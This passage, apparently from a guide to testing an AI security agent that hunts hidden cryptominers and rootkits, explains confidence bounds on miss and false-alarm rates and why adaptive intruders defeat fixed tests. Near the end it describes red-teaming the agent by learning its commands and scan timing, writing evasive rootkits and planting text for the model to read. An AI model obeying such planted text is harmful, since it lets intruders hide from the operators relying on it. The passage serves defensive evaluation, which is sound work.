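Suppose the agent finds the miner on all 30 hosts with a hidden kernel module. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If the agent misses a share p of such hosts, the probability of no misses in 30 independent trials is (1 − p)³⁰. The upper limit at 95% confidence is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

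A perfect score is therefore roughly consistent with a true miss rate of about 10%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) derives this formula for small medical trials in which no patient has a particular side effect. It also cites an earlier warning that a diagnostic test with no observed misses can make people unreasonably optimistic.

| Independent trials with no misses | Upper limit on the miss rate |
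|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 149 | 2% |
| 299 | 1% |

One miss in 30 trials raises the limit to 14.9%. The same formula applies to false alarms. An agent that raises none on 30 clean hosts could still have a false alarm rate of 9.5%, or about 95 false alarms across 1,000 clean hosts.

The usual formula for error bars fails here because it gives a margin of zero when every trial succeeds. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, show that it also gives error bars that are too narrow in less extreme cases, and recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals, which are usable for small tests. With 100 test questions, the usual formula's 95% intervals contained the true score only 92.5% of the time.

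These calculations depend on how many independent hosts the test includes. If the operator runs the agent ten times on each of three hosts, the 30 results are not independent. In the worst case, every run on a host has the same outcome, so the test has only three independent trials and the upper limit is 63%. The operator should vary the Linux distribution, the workload and the miner's location, and report each concealment level separately. Otherwise, a perfect overall score across 150 hosts could hide that only five of them had edited process records.

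### Intruders who know the test

The 9.5% limit applies only to hosts like those in the test. Suppose the agent detects five known techniques every time and misses a sixth every time. If intruders chose among the six at random, the miss rate would be one in six, or about 17%. An intruder who knew how the agent worked would choose the sixth and avoid detection every time. Testers could not discover this weakness by running more trials of the first five techniques.

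In the experiments against unhide, the researchers designed their rootkit around the tool they wanted to defeat. An intruder can do the same with an agent by learning which commands it runs, which sources it compares and when it scans. Passing a test with Diamorphine and other public rootkits therefore shows that the agent can handle those rootkits, but is weak evidence that it can handle one built to deceive it.

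The operator can get better evidence from a team of human testers who know the whole arrangement, including the prompt, the collectors and the comparison code. The team should be free to write new rootkits, plant text for the model to read and try again after each failure. CISA suggests that mature security teams imitate intruders' methods to check new defences, and coordinate with the defenders so nobody mistakes the exercise for a real attack.

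A successful bypass proves that a weakness exists, and the operator can add that bypass to the regular test. If the team finds no bypass in a week, another team or a longer test might still find one. The operator should repeat the test after any change to the model, the prompt, the kernel or the collectors, because any such change can introduce a new weakness.
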